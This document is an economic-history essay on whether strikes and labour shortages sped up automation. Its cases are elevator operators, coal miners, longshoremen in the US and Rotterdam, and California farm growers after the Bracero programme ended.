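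Doors were more dangerous. Powered doors were available in the mid-1920s, but Otis left them off its operatorless elevators, and Gray suspects they were not yet safe enough to run unattended. By 1954 a passenger could hold a door open by putting a hand against its rubber edge. Otis (1960) advertised electronic doors that detected a passenger and reversed before touching anyone. The company also promised faster service, since a few seconds saved at every stop add up in a busy building.

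An emergency telephone or loudspeaker let a passenger stuck between floors talk to an engineer, which replaced the reassurance of having an operator there. Westinghouse, a rival manufacturer, added recorded messages in 1954, one of which, according to Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*, began "Be calm".

Some of these improvements came after 1945, so the strike might have encouraged manufacturers to finish them. But Otis had been working on elevators without operators since the 1890s and had applied for a patent on a form of group control twenty years before the strike, which at most sped up work already under way.

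### Why owners got rid of their operators

The number of elevator operators in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to the union leader Thomas Shortman, quoted in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). That is about 9% a year. The figures are round and start five years after the strike, so they cannot show whether the number was already falling before 1945 or fell faster afterwards.

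Developers of new buildings would have bought automatic elevators to save on wages even if no operator had ever gone on strike, provided that tenants were willing to ride in them. The Evanston system cost only 2.5% more to install than elevators with operators. On a $400,000 installation, the difference would have been $10,000, which is what ten operators earned in a year at the 1927 rate, and pay had risen since.

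The building boom therefore strongly influenced how quickly automatic elevators spread. The New Orleans building was the first in a wave of office construction there after two decades of very little building. Each new building let its owner choose automatic elevators without scrapping existing equipment.

Owners of older buildings had to scrap working equipment, so the decision was closer for them. Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945) reported that office workers climbed the stairs of the Empire State Building during the strike. The building's management waited eighteen years before starting to convert 58 of its 74 elevators, at a cost of $2 million. It planned to dismiss 65 of its 100 operators and expected to recover the money within five years, which implies that each operator cost about $6,000 a year. On those figures, the conversion made financial sense even without counting the benefit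 of avoiding strikes.

The strike may still have contributed by raising wages, since the arbitrator's terms favoured the workers. This is probably the best argument for the popular story, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the operators' later pay came from the 1945 settlement.

Owners had less reason to fear another strike when the new elevators arrived than they had in 1945, which weakens that fear as an explanation for automation. According to 32BJ SEIU, the 1945 strike ended with a ten-year peace agreement, which would have run until about 1955. In 1947 Congress also passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which, as Parziale notes, targeted the sympathy strikes that had made the 1945 walkout so powerful. Still, an elevator lasts for decades, and a cautious owner might have looked beyond 1955.

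Passengers' fear helps explain why operators stayed on after elevators could run without them. *The New Yorker* reported in 1954 that most elevators going into the city's big new buildings were automatic, but that owners would keep operators in them until tenants were "brave enough to do their own button pushing". An owner worried about strikes might also have installed automatic elevators and kept the operators, because passengers could press the buttons themselves during a strike. But the magazine gave only the tenants' fear as the reason. By 1963 the fear had partly shifted from the machine to other passengers, and some young women would not board an empty car because they worried about who might get in next.

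### Why the order of events proves so little

Operators struck so often that automatic elevators were almost bound to arrive soon after a strike. If Otis had perfected them in 1938, people could have told the same story about the strike of 1936.

The end of the war also helps explain both events. Unions had promised not to strike during the war, and Time noted in 1945 that they were free of that pledge. Peace also freed steel and workers for new office buildings, which needed elevators. The strike and the automatic elevators could therefore have come within a few years of each other even if neither had affected the other.

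A better test is whether cities without a large strike automated later, but no published study appears to have compared them. If the New York strike had been the main cause, one would expect New York to have led and other cities to have lagged well behind, but the first two office buildings with the new elevators were in Dallas and New Orleans. Operators also disappeared across the whole country. The economist James Bessen found that automation had eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 census, the elevator operator, as Quartz reported in *Over the Last 60 Years, Automation Has Totally Eliminated Just One US Occupation*.

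Two buildings are a small sample, though, and a proper comparison across cities would also have problems. Operators struck in Chicago and Philadelphia too, so those cities could not serve as controls. Landlords elsewhere could read about the New York strike, and Otis sold the same elevators everywhere, so comparing cities would miss any effect the strike had nationwide.

Economists have studied telephone operators, who did a similar job, in far more detail. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) used linked census records to follow them as AT&T mechanised more than half of the American network between 1920 and 1940. Ten years later, operators whose exchanges had changed over were more likely to be in lower-paid work or to have left the labour force. The study covers automation's effects on workers, not its causes. Measuring the effect of the 1945 strike would require data on when individual buildings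 converted, in New York and elsewhere, and how fast owners were already converting before the strike.

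## Coal mines and docks: unions that bargained over machines

American coal miners struck far more often than elevator operators did, but their union wanted the machines. John L. Lewis, who led the United Mine Workers from 1920 to 1960, thought every mine should pay high wages and any mine too inefficient to do so should close. Thousands of companies mined soft coal, the main American kind. When demand was weak, they cut prices and then cut wages to make up for it. Fisher and James (1955), in *Postscript*, a chapter on the industry in the 1940s, describe this spiral as typical of much of the 1920s and the early 1930s.

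If every company had to pay the same high wage, none could undercut the others by paying miners less. Small mines without machinery would go out of business, and large ones would mechanise. By the late 1940s coal was also losing customers to oil. According to *Mechanization Agreement* (David, 2024), Lewis decided to use the union's power to reorganise the industry in this way, expecting fewer miners on higher pay.

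Under the National Bituminous Coal Wage Agreement of 1950, the union would not resist machines, and the miners would get a share of the proceeds. That share came partly as wages and partly as a royalty of 30 cents a ton, which went to the union's welfare fund. In 1952 Lewis won another 10 cents a ton, Time reported, along with a raise of $1.90 on a basic daily wage of $16.35. A company that replaced a miner with a machine saved his wage but still owed the royalty. The fund's income therefore depended on how much coal the mines produced, not on how many people dug it, which made mechanisation easier for the union to accept.

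### Machines, wages and lost customers

The agreement came too late to have started mechanisation. Machines loaded 31% of soft coal in 1939 and 67% in 1949, a gain of 3.6 percentage points a year. The share reached 73% in 1951, so if anything the pace slowed slightly. The agreement probably mattered more for the next generation of equipment. The West Virginia Encyclopedia's *Coal Mine Mechanization* describes how continuous-mining machines and conveyor belts reduced the need for workers during the 1950s.

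It is also unclear how much of the earlier mechanisation depended on high wages. Fisher and James reprint federal cost figures for 1945. Labour cost $2.27 a ton in mines that loaded by hand and $1.68 in mines that loaded by machine, a saving of 59 cents. All other costs were only 6 cents a ton higher in the mechanised mines. On those averages, machine loading would have paid even if miners had earned a small fraction of their actual wages. But mines differed, and many of those still loading by hand in 1945 may have had seams too thin for the machines, or too little coal left to justify buying them. Miners' hourly pay rose by 78% over the next six years, which would have raised the saving to about $1.05 a ton and made machines worthwhile for some of these mines.

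The total number of days that miners worked is one measure of what happened to jobs. The figures for 1939 to 1951 come from Fisher and James, and those for 1960 from the US Bureau of Mines.

| Year | Coal mined, million tons | Miners | Tons per miner per day | Total days worked, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 395 | 422,000 | 5.3 | 75 |
| 1947 | 631 | 419,000 | 6.4 | 98 |
| 1951 | 534 | 373,000 | 7.1 | 76 |
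| 1960 | 416 | 169,000 | 12.8 | 32 |

Between 1947, a record year for production, and 1951, the amount of work fell by 23%. Lower production alone would have cut it by 15%, so lost sales reduced work more than machines did in those years. Between 1951 and 1960, the amount of work fell by 57%, but lower production alone would have cut it by only 22%. Most of the rest came from a rise in output per miner, to which both surface mining and underground machines contributed.

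The union's wage demands might also have caused some of the lost sales by making coal expensive. The price of coal at the mine rose by 165% between 1939 and 1951. If price had been the main problem, power stations would probably have switched fuels fastest, because they buy in bulk and compare costs closely. But coal's share of power station fuel fell only from 75% to 66%. Its share of locomotive fuel fell from 78% to 31%, mainly because railways were replacing steam engines with diesels, and its share of the fuel used to heat homes and businesses fell from 33% to 20%.

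Rising prices are an even weaker explanation in the 1950s. Dissent's *The Breakdown of Labor's Social Contract* notes that coal prices stayed stable over the decade while production fell by 20%. Savings from mechanization covered the raises. Cheaper coal might still have kept some customers, but the union did not drive them away by steadily raising the price of coal.

Strikes may have done more harm than wages. In 1949, when the union also imposed a three-day week, miners lost 16.7 million days of work to 421 stoppages, about a quarter as many days as they worked that year. Coal Age's *1950s* (2012), a trade magazine's history of the decade, argues that such erratic production practically drove customers to gas and oil. A family that ran out of coal during a strike had a good reason to buy an oil furnace, and was unlikely to switch back when the strike ended. Strikes could therefore eliminate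 mining jobs even if mines bought no machines.

### The rules that Pacific longshoremen sold

Longshoremen, who load and unload ships, had more control over their work than miners did. After an 83-day strike in 1934, Pacific coast longshoremen won a hiring hall that they ran jointly with employers to share out the jobs. Over the next 25 years they added rules about how to do the work, some through contracts and arbitration and others by refusing to work any other way.

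One rule limited the weight of each sling load moved on or off a ship. Others set the number of men in a gang, and in some gangs half the men rested while the other half worked. Employers also complained about "multiple handling", in which longshoremen moved cargo more often than necessary. For example, if a truck delivered goods already stacked on a pallet, the rules could require workers to unstack and restack them before loading.

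These rules did not keep out every new method. According to Waterfront Action, a site on the history of the Pacific docks, unloading a ship full of bagged raw sugar took 6,650 hours of work. In 1942 sugar began to arrive loose, and conveyor belts cut that to 1,000 hours. By the late 1950s the union's leaders thought they could not hold out much longer. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, union president Harry Bridges and his colleagues believed that "guerrilla warfare" against new methods would eventually lead to a showdown, with little support from other unions or the government. Their members also wanted better pensions and health benefits. So the leaders decided to give up the rules in exchange for payment while employers were still willing to pay.

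The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change methods of work, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring unnecessary men. It abolished multiple handling and relaxed the weight limits wherever methods had changed. A gang loading a ship by hand still needed at least twelve men, not counting a gang boss, but only eight if machines stowed the cargo. If the two sides disagreed about how many men a new method required, the employer could use its own number until an arbitrator decided.

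In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already set aside, for a total of $29 million. Part of the fund paid for benefits such as early retirement. The rest guaranteed longshoremen a minimum number of hours' pay each week if machines reduced their work. The guarantee covered only "fully registered" men and did not apply when a slump in trade reduced work. The union promised to keep working during disputes, and employers could deduct up to $13,650 from the fund for each day of an illegal stoppage.

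That promise was valuable to a company thinking of buying expensive cranes, because it reduced the danger of hold-up. FoundSF estimates that employers saved about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. If so, the fund cost them about a seventh of that, although they also paid for wage increases. The union may have sold the rules too cheaply, but it could not easily have known their value, because the greatest savings would come from containers, which had only just arrived.

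### Containers on both coasts

A container is a steel box that a crane can lift from a truck to a ship without anyone touching the goods inside. Waterfront Action estimates that containers cut the longshore work on one ship from 11,088 hours to about 850. Containers were already in use before the agreement. Malcom McLean's first container ship left Newark, on the Atlantic coast, in 1956, and the Matson line was carrying containers from California to Hawaii by 1958.

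Containers spread on both coasts, so the Pacific agreement probably brought them forward by a few years at most. It had a clearer effect on ordinary cargo, where employers could start using smaller gangs and larger loads straight away. Air Freight News credits the agreement with helping Pacific ports gain from the growth of container trade with Asia in the 1960s, and says that Atlantic and Gulf of Mexico ports missed out because their workers resisted. This overstates the contrast, because the Atlantic and Gulf union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), also took money for containers. Since 1960 its employers have paid a royalty, now $1 for each ton of containerised cargo that other workers pack or unpack.

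Pacific longshoremen accepted the machines partly because the work became easier, as the union's former research director Lincoln Fairley later wrote. But the agreement did not settle who should pack the containers. Warehouse workers, mostly members of another union, the Teamsters, could do that miles from the water, and a container packed inland needed only a few minutes of a longshoreman's time. This was the main issue in the strike of 1971–72, which closed the Pacific ports for 134 days.

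The longshoremen won a tax of $1 a ton on containers that others packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974). They also won a weekly guarantee of 36 hours' pay for fully registered workers and 18 hours for a second group. Freight companies that used Teamsters complained to the National Labor Relations Board, and within months a federal judge ruled the tax illegal, though the pay guarantee survived. The union had much less power over work that had moved inland than over work on the dock.

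The Pacific union has continued to bargain over machines rather than ban them. When the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) defended a plan to automate a Los Angeles terminal, it traced employers' rights to the 1960 agreement. A union-commissioned study described by SupplyChainBrain found that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs. S&P Global reported that in the next round of bargaining, the union secured a set number of mechanics at automated terminals but had less success undoing its earlier concessions.

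### The Atlantic and Gulf strike of 2024

The ILA took a harder line, declaring that it would not accept even semi-automation, The Maritime Executive reported. In October 2024 it closed the Atlantic and Gulf ports for three days in its first coastwide strike since 1977. Fortune (2025) put the number of strikers at 45,000. They went back to work when employers offered a 62% raise over six years, but the offer depended on an agreement about automation by 15 January. The two sides reached that agreement a week before the deadline, and nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025).

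The dispute centred on the union's opposition to rail-mounted cranes that stack containers in the yard. The cranes do part of the job automatically, and a worker in an office guides the rest by video. One worker can run several cranes at once. Terminals in Virginia and in Bayonne, New Jersey, had used them with the union's consent since 2014 (Journal of Commerce, 2024).

The *Master Contract*, which the union signed with USMX, the employers' alliance, in March 2025, runs until 30 September 2030. It raises the top hourly wage in steps from $39 to $63, and the rate has been $54 since October 2026. It bans fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remote control of the large cranes that lift containers on and off ships.

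Before buying other new technology, the employer must notify the union and has 120 days to reach a local agreement on staffing. If that fails, a joint committee has another 30 days, and the dispute then goes to binding arbitration. The process could take seven months or more, but the union cannot block the technology indefinitely. The main difference from the Pacific agreement of 1960 is that Pacific employers could use their own staffing levels during a dispute, while Atlantic employers have to wait.

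For new yard cranes, the contract also requires at least one operator per crane whenever a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. If one person could run four cranes, a terminal with 36 cranes would need nine operators on a shift without this rule and 36 with it. At $63 an hour, the 27 extra operators would cost about $3.4 million a year for a single full-time shift, before benefits. The raise would normally give the employer more reason to do without those operators, but it cannot do so until the rule changes. The employer might still buy the cranes because they stack containers closer together, which helps in a small yard.

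The Port of Virginia tested these terms almost immediately. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the port planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it already had. The first had arrived by April 2025, according to The New York Sun's *Longshoremen Union Sues To Block Efforts To Improve Automation, Efficiency*. That was six months after the strike, and cranes this size usually take longer than that to order and build, so the strike almost certainly did not cause the purchase.

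In August 2025 the union sued the state port authority, claiming that the port had installed the cranes without consulting it. The authority replied, among other things, that it did not employ the workers and so had no obligation to recognise the contract, according to World Port Development (2026). The company that runs the terminals employs them. A federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026, mainly on technical grounds. The union could file it again, according to FreightWaves' *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*.

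Under the contract, a terminal that breaks the rules on technology owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is only slightly more than the hypothetical terminal would save on one shift, so the fine alone might not deter a large port. The union can also stop work if a terminal refuses to acknowledge a violation, which is a much stronger threat.

### Rotterdam's strike over jobs

Rotterdam, the busiest container port in Europe, began automating in the early 1990s, long before its dockworkers went on strike over it. By 2015 new terminals were opening and the port had more capacity than it needed. Fortune (2015) reported that the unions estimated automation would eliminate nearly 20% of the port's jobs within two years. They demanded a promise of no layoffs for nine years, and employers offered four and a half.

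On 7 January 2016 the dockworkers walked out for 24 hours. Motherboard described it as the port's first strike in 13 years. The two sides reached an agreement that July. Employers promised job security until 1 July 2020 to workers who had held permanent contracts since the start of 2015, according to Maritime Professional's *Rotterdam Unions, Container Firms Reach Deal on Job Security* (2016). Workers aged 60 and over could work shorter hours. The agreement also protected about 120 workers in a labour pool that served several terminals, according to *Agreement on job security reached at Port of Rotterdam*, a statement from ETF, the European transport unions' federation.

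Four and a half years from January 2016 is July 2020, so the guarantee ended about when it would have under the employers' original offer, although the strike may have improved the other terms. The automation went ahead. The machines clearly came first and caused the resistance, so Rotterdam is no evidence that strikes lead employers to automate. It suggests that a union can protect its current members without delaying the machines much, if at all.

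### How automated the ports are now

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, compared the ten largest American container ports with ten large foreign ones in *Port Infrastructure* (2024). As of June 2023, only four of the American ports had automated equipment for moving containers in at least one terminal, compared with nine of the foreign ports. All twenty used simpler technology, such as gates that identify trucks automatically.

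American ports with such equipment include Los Angeles and Long Beach on the Pacific, and Virginia and New York-New Jersey on the Atlantic. Neither union kept it out entirely, but the Pacific terminals have automated more. Labor Notes reported in January 2025 that the country's only fully autonomous cranes were on the Pacific coast. At one Long Beach terminal, driverless vehicles also carry the containers.

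Some of the gap between American and foreign ports is due to unions. GAO interviewed 18 American port authorities and terminal operators, and a few of the operators said they had decided against automated equipment because it might harm their workers or because they expected the union to resist. A few ports and operators also said that contracts requiring a minimum number of workers reduced the benefits of automating. This is unusually direct evidence that resistance slowed automation, though operators might blame the union for decisions they made for other reasons.

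American ports had several other reasons to automate less than the foreign ports GAO studied. GAO chose those ports from the 21 busiest in the world, and most American ports are smaller. One person GAO interviewed thought a terminal needed to handle the equivalent of at least 2.5 to 3 million twenty-foot containers a year to justify the investment, which is more than most American ports handle. Many foreign ports also move a large share of their containers from one ship to another, which is easier to automate than loading trucks and trains. The number of containers arriving at the largest American ports also varies a lot, according to Maritime Professional's *US Port Labor Talks Resume with Spotlight on Automation*, and a fixed automated system cannot expand and shrink with demand.

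Automated equipment can also be slower than conventional equipment. Two terminal operators, one American and one foreign, told GAO that theirs was still slower after several years. Some American ports might therefore have chosen not to automate even if their workers had no union.

### Craft unions and industrial unions

The political scientist Adam Parker argues in *Adapt or Resist?* (2022) that whether a union accepts machines or fights them depends on how many different occupations it represents. An industrial union represents everyone in a workplace, from cleaners to machinists. A new machine threatens some of its members, but the others may benefit if the company becomes more profitable, so they have little reason to join a costly strike against it. A craft union represents a single occupation, so a machine that can do that occupation's work threatens all of its members, while the benefits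 go to people outside the union.

To test this, Parker compared two American cases from the decades after the Second World War. The first was the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and particularly its industrial unions. In 1956 its president said "labor welcomes these technological changes". The federation asked for retraining, early retirement and severance pay, and it wanted employers to shrink their workforces by not replacing people who left. Parker found in the federation's archives that its leaders knew which members would lose from automation and had considered opposing it. The second case was the New York local of the typographers' union, whose members set type for the city's newspapers. The local kept automation out for more than a decade.

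Parker acknowledges that industrial unions also tend to be larger and to have less skilled members, and either difference might explain the result. Another problem with the comparison is that the typographers were bargaining over machines that would replace them, so automation was harder for them to welcome than for the AFL-CIO, a federation making general statements about technology.

Lewis's miners, whom Parker did not study, fit the theory fairly well. They belonged to an industrial union that accepted machines, but the remaining miners gained at the expense of a great many others.

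The Pacific longshoremen fit Parker's theory less well. The theory concerns the group of workers who bargain together, and most of the men covered by the 1960 agreement did similar work, so they should have fought the machines. But Parker allows an exception when most members expect to keep their jobs, and the agreement gave fully registered men good reason to expect this. It offered no such guarantee to men without full registration, which made them the easiest to do without. Rotterdam's dockworkers, whose union Parker classes as a craft union, went on strike but settled once their current jobs were safe. Whether a union accepts machines may depend as much on whether employers can afford to protect its members as on how many occupations it represents.

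### Ports that cargo cannot easily avoid

A union that wants to stop a machine may lack the power to do it. Lewis could not have kept machines out of coal mining for long, because about a fifth of the coal came from mines outside his union and customers could buy oil or gas instead. New York's typographers had more power, because a newspaper that misses a day cannot sell that day's edition later. But readers and advertisers could turn to television, and four of the city's seven main daily newspapers had disappeared by 1967.

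Longshoremen can make a stoppage very expensive because so much trade has to pass through a few ports. Dockworkers at a single port often have limited bargaining power, since a ship bound for Rotterdam, for example, can unload at Antwerp instead. The ILA's contract covers ports from Maine to Texas, so a shipping line cannot avoid it by sailing to the next harbour. The line could use Pacific ports, but a different union controls those, and the containers would then have to cross the country by train or truck. Port employers also have to stay on the coast, whereas a carmaker that dislikes its union can build its next factory somewhere else.

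Labor Notes, which supports unions, says that port employers want automated equipment partly to weaken the effect of strikes. But the same ability to strike lets the union hold out for concessions before employers can install the equipment.

The government can also take the power away. In 1971, when only the Pacific ports were on strike, President Nixon doubted that he had grounds to ask a court to end the strike. The Atlantic and Gulf longshoremen walked out too in October, and within days he obtained a court order sending the Pacific strikers back to work. In 2024 President Biden chose not to intervene, and that December President-elect Trump backed the union's campaign against automation. Neither will be president when the contract expires in September 2030. By then employers will be paying $63 an hour at the top of the scale, so they will have more reason than they did in 2024 to buy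 out the staffing rules.

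## The end of the Bracero programme and the mechanisation of farms

The coal miners and longshoremen were still at work when the machines arrived, so their employers had to bargain with them. In 1965, by contrast, the government had just stopped American fruit and vegetable growers from hiring braceros, the Mexican farm workers who had picked much of their crop.

The United States and Mexico set up the Bracero programme in 1942, during the Second World War. At its height it supplied almost half a million seasonal workers a year, usually on contracts of six weeks to six months. Critics said it kept American farm workers poor. A Berkeley sociologist told Congress that extending the programme was like "repealing the law of gravity", since more workers had to mean lower wages. In March 1962 the Kennedy administration made braceros less attractive to growers by raising the wage that growers had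 to offer them. The programme ended on 31 December 1964.

Opponents of the Bracero programme hoped that ending it would force growers to hire Americans and pay them more. A few economists doubted this, and two of them predicted in 1965 that mechanisation would cancel out almost all of any rise in wages.

### Why wages did not rise

The Secretary of Labor soon announced that ending the programme had created tens of thousands of jobs for Americans. He pointed to three states where more Americans were doing seasonal farm work, but did not check whether their numbers had also risen in states that had never used braceros.

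In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) used government archives to find how many braceros had worked in each state, then grouped the states by the share of Mexicans in their seasonal farm workforce in 1955. The share was above 20% in six states, including California and Texas. If losing braceros raised wages, farm pay should have grown faster in those six states after 1964 than elsewhere. It grew at about the same rate as in states that had used a few braceros, and more slowly than in states that had used none. Growers in the six states did not hire noticeably more Americans either.

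Clemens and colleagues calculate that, in a state where braceros had made up 30% of the seasonal workforce, losing them should have raised farm wages by about 12% if growers changed nothing else. If growers could respond only by buying more of the equipment they already used, wages should have risen by about 3%. The actual wage data are consistent with a rise of at most 2%.

Their explanation is that a machine can put a ceiling on wages. Suppose some growers pick a crop by hand, others use a machine, and both methods are equally profitable. When workers leave, growers who pick by hand compete for the rest, which pushes wages up. Higher wages make the machine cheaper than picking by hand, so some of these growers switch to it and need fewer workers. They keep switching until the remaining hand-picked farms can find enough workers at the old wage. If no machine exists, wages can rise further,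 but only until another crop becomes more profitable.

Growers might also have replaced the braceros with Mexicans working illegally, which would have kept wages down without machines. Clemens and colleagues think this was rare at first. Almost all the braceros who came in 1963 and 1964 registered their return to Mexico, and arrests at the border did not rise much in the next few years.

### The tomato harvester

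California's canning tomatoes depended on braceros more than any other crop did. *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture* (Runsten and LeVeen, 1981) estimates that braceros made up 80 to 90% of the workers at the peak of the harvest in the programme's last years. The harvest required between 30,000 and 50,000 people.

The University of California became interested in a tomato harvester because of labour shortages and strikes during the Second World War. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder there, realised that a machine would crush ordinary tomatoes, so he set out to breed a tougher one. According to Soundings' *Revolution in the Tomato Industry*, he tested tomatoes by throwing them onto the road and bred from the ones that survived. The plants also had to ripen all at once, because the machine cut down the whole vine. In 1949 Hanna began working with an agricultural engineer, Coby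 Lorenzen, who spent about ten years looking for a way to separate the fruit from the vines. Another engineer, Steven Sluka, solved the problem by adapting a device from grain harvesters. Two thousand people watched a test of the machine in September 1960. The next year Hanna released a suitable tomato, VF-145, and the first 25 machines went into use.

So the end of the programme cannot have caused the invention of the harvester, although the prospect of it probably helped. For most of the 1950s, California's tomato growers gave Hanna only small grants, such as $1,000 in 1956. In 1959, when Congress began to discuss ending the programme, the growers paid for a "crash program" of research. Someone would probably have built a harvester anyway, since a team at Michigan State University had started on one in 1957, according to Invention & Technology.

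The end of the programme had a much clearer effect on adoption. The figures below come from Runsten and LeVeen.

| Year | Share of crop picked by machine | Weeks of harvest work per 1,000 tons | Tomato harvest wage (1960 = 100) | US farm wage (1960 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.5% | 158 | 105 | 103 |
| 1962 | 1.3% | 125 | 96 | 105 |
| 1963 | 1.3% | 125 | 101 | 108 |
| 1964 | 3.5% | 126 | 104 | 113 |
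| 1965 | 20% | 108 | 131 | 118 |
| 1966 | 70% | 92 | 138 | 126 |
| 1967 | 80% | 78 | 135 | 139 |
| 1968 | 92% | 60 | 155 | 150 |
| 1969 | 98% | 54 | 168 | 166 |
| 1970 | 100% | 46 | 169 | 179 |

Machines picked almost none of the crop while growers could still hire braceros, but most of it two years after the programme ended. The self-acting mule spread more slowly, and accounted for less than a tenth of mule spindles ten years after the strike that led to it.

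The wage columns show the effect of the ceiling. Pay in the tomato harvest rose by 26% in 1965, while pay on American farms generally rose by about 4%. But from 1964 to 1970, tomato pay rose by 63% and farm pay generally by 58%, so harvest workers kept very little of their lead. Harvesting the crop also took 59% less labour in 1970 than in 1964, even though the crop was 12% bigger.

New machines often spread slowly and then suddenly, so the harvester might have spread quickly in the mid-1960s even if the programme had continued. Clemens and colleagues compare California with Ohio, which had hardly any braceros, and find no similar jump there. This is modest evidence, because Ohio is only one state and has a different climate and smaller farms. The timing of California growers' purchases is better evidence. Runsten and LeVeen write that the tomato varieties available when growers bought the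 machines were still too soft and ripened too unevenly to prevent large losses, and that breeders did not overcome this until after 1970. Growers who could still hire braceros would have had good reason to wait for a better tomato. The end of the programme therefore probably led growers to adopt the harvester several years earlier, perhaps about five.

It also seems unlikely that growers let the programme die because they already had the machine. Representatives of states that used braceros kept supporting the programme to the end. Support collapsed in 1963 only among representatives of states that did not rely on it.

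### Crops without a machine

Growers of other crops lost their braceros on the same day, but most had no machine to buy. Clemens and colleagues studied six of these crops, which were asparagus, fresh strawberries, lettuce, celery, pickling cucumbers and citrus fruit. Production of five of the six fell in the states that had relied on braceros, compared with other states, and stayed down for years. Tomato and cotton production fell only briefly. California grew 4.9 million tons of canning tomatoes in 1968, up from 3 million in 1964, according to USDA's *California Processing Tomatoes, 1920-2006* (2007).

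Runsten and LeVeen found that growers adapted to the programme's end in several ways. Lettuce and lemon growers reorganised how they recruited and managed workers. Strawberry growers turned to sharecropping, in which families tend a plot in return for part of the crop. Production of white asparagus, which took even more labour than green, left California. American canners packed 65 million pounds of it in 1964, 31 million in 1965 and 6 million in 1970. Taiwan had just started growing it for export and took over the European market, and the main American producer moved its operation to Mexico. Taiwan's growers would have been strong competitors even if the programme had continued, so the end of the programme does not explain the whole decline.

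The case of sugar beets suggests that mechanisation slows when cheap labour returns. By the end of the Second World War, machines were already harvesting California's whole crop, but people still had to thin the young plants each spring. New planting machines and weedkillers could have replaced much of this work. Runsten and LeVeen argue that a large influx of illegal immigrants in the 1960s slowed the adoption of these methods, and in 1976 workers still did 40% of the thinning by hand. This does not necessarily contradict the border figures, which cover only the first few years.

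### Patents for harvesting machines

The shortage seems to have led people to invent new machines as well as buy existing ones. In *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, San (2021) searched the text of American patents for harvesting and mowing machines between 1948 and 1985 and matched each patent to one of 16 crops. Patenting rose more for crops that had depended more on foreign workers. Each extra percentage point in the foreign share of a crop's seasonal labour in 1964 was associated with about 3.3% more patents a year after the programme ended.

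The increase in patents peaked after three or four years and lasted for at least fifteen. Some inventors must have had designs nearly ready in 1964, but these cannot explain patents from the late 1970s. The effect was strongest for harvesting, which took about half of the labour on a typical crop. It was much weaker for cultivating, and San found no clear effect for working the soil. This fits Acemoglu's condition, under which scarce labour encourages technology that replaces workers.

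A selection of the crops shows how much they varied. The later period is four years longer, so a small rise in the total may mean no rise per year.

| Crop | Foreign share of seasonal work, 1964 | Patents, 1948–64 | Patents, 1965–85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettuce | 55% | 9 | 16 |
| Sugarcane | 47% | 38 | 117 |
| Tomatoes | 26% | 26 | 95 |
| Citrus | 22% | 42 | 159 |
| Sugar beets | 20% | 63 | 54 |
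| Cotton | 4% | 494 | 278 |
| Potatoes | 4% | 139 | 74 |
| Grapes | 3% | 13 | 124 |

Patents fell for only three of the 16 crops (cotton, potatoes and sugar beets), and growers of all three already had harvesting machines before 1964. This is a problem for the comparison because earlier mechanisation may have caused both the low foreign share and the fall in patents. Cotton growers needed few braceros in 1964 partly because machines had replaced them, and inventors may have lost interest in cotton because they had largely solved the problem of harvesting it by machine.

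The pattern still holds without these three crops, but it is weaker. Among the rest, the median crop with a foreign share above 10% had 2.5 times as many patents in the later period, while the median crop with a share below 5% had 1.7 times as many. San also predicted each crop's reliance on braceros from how close to Mexico it grew and how many people of Mexican origin lived nearby in 1940, neither of which depends on how far its harvest had been mechanised by 1964. Using these predictions, the estimated effect was about the same or larger, between 3.0% and 4.8% per percentage point.

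Lettuce had the highest share of foreign workers but still produced few patents, so a pressing need for a machine evidently does not make one easy to design. Grapes, by contrast, had hardly any foreign workers but the largest increase in patents. Runsten and LeVeen describe how cotton pickers in California used to arrive a few weeks early to pick grapes. Once machines picked the cotton, fewer of them came, and work began on a grape harvester. Grape workers also went on strike in 1965 and expanded the strike into a national boycott, so fear of the union may have encouraged inventors too. The patent counts cannot separate the two explanations.

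### The Mississippi flood of 1927

Southern cotton planters had lost workers in a very different way, after the Mississippi flood of 1927. The river broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. The Red Cross set up refugee camps, which held 45% of the Black population of the flooded areas in Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. In practice, powerful white planters controlled the camps. Guards forced Black men to work and beat those they caught trying to leave, and planters could apply to have "their" labour sent back. Many Black families still left for the North.

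Hornbeck and Naidu (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, compared flooded counties with similar unflooded counties in the same states. By 1930 the Black share of the population had fallen by 14% in the flooded counties relative to the unflooded ones, and it did not recover. The total population barely changed, because more white people moved in. The planters had lost workers who had few alternatives and whom they could pay very little.

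Farmers in the flooded counties had replaced their lost equipment by 1930. By 1940 they had considerably more machinery than farmers in the dry counties, and the gap kept widening. Because farmers also replaced their mules and horses at first, and the gap in machinery opened later, the need to replace destroyed equipment with modern machines seems unlikely to explain it. Hornbeck and Naidu found little sign of similar changes near other large southern rivers that had not flooded, which makes it less likely that river counties were about to mechanise anyway. Differences after 1940 are harder to attribute to the flood, because so much else changed in the South.

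Mechanising did not make the planters better off. If it had, land in the flooded counties should have become more valuable, and it did not. San found that after the Bracero programme ended, farmland in the counties that had relied most on braceros even lost value compared with farmland in other counties in the same group of states. Growers and planters had preferred cheap labour while they could get it, and machines were their best option without it rather than a profitable opportunity they had overlooked.

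### Scarcity without a union

These studies are good evidence that employers adopt machines sooner when they lose cheap workers, if a suitable machine exists. The patent study adds fairly good evidence that a shortage of workers encourages invention. But a shortage is different from a strike or a union contract, because workers who have left cannot object to the machines that replace them.

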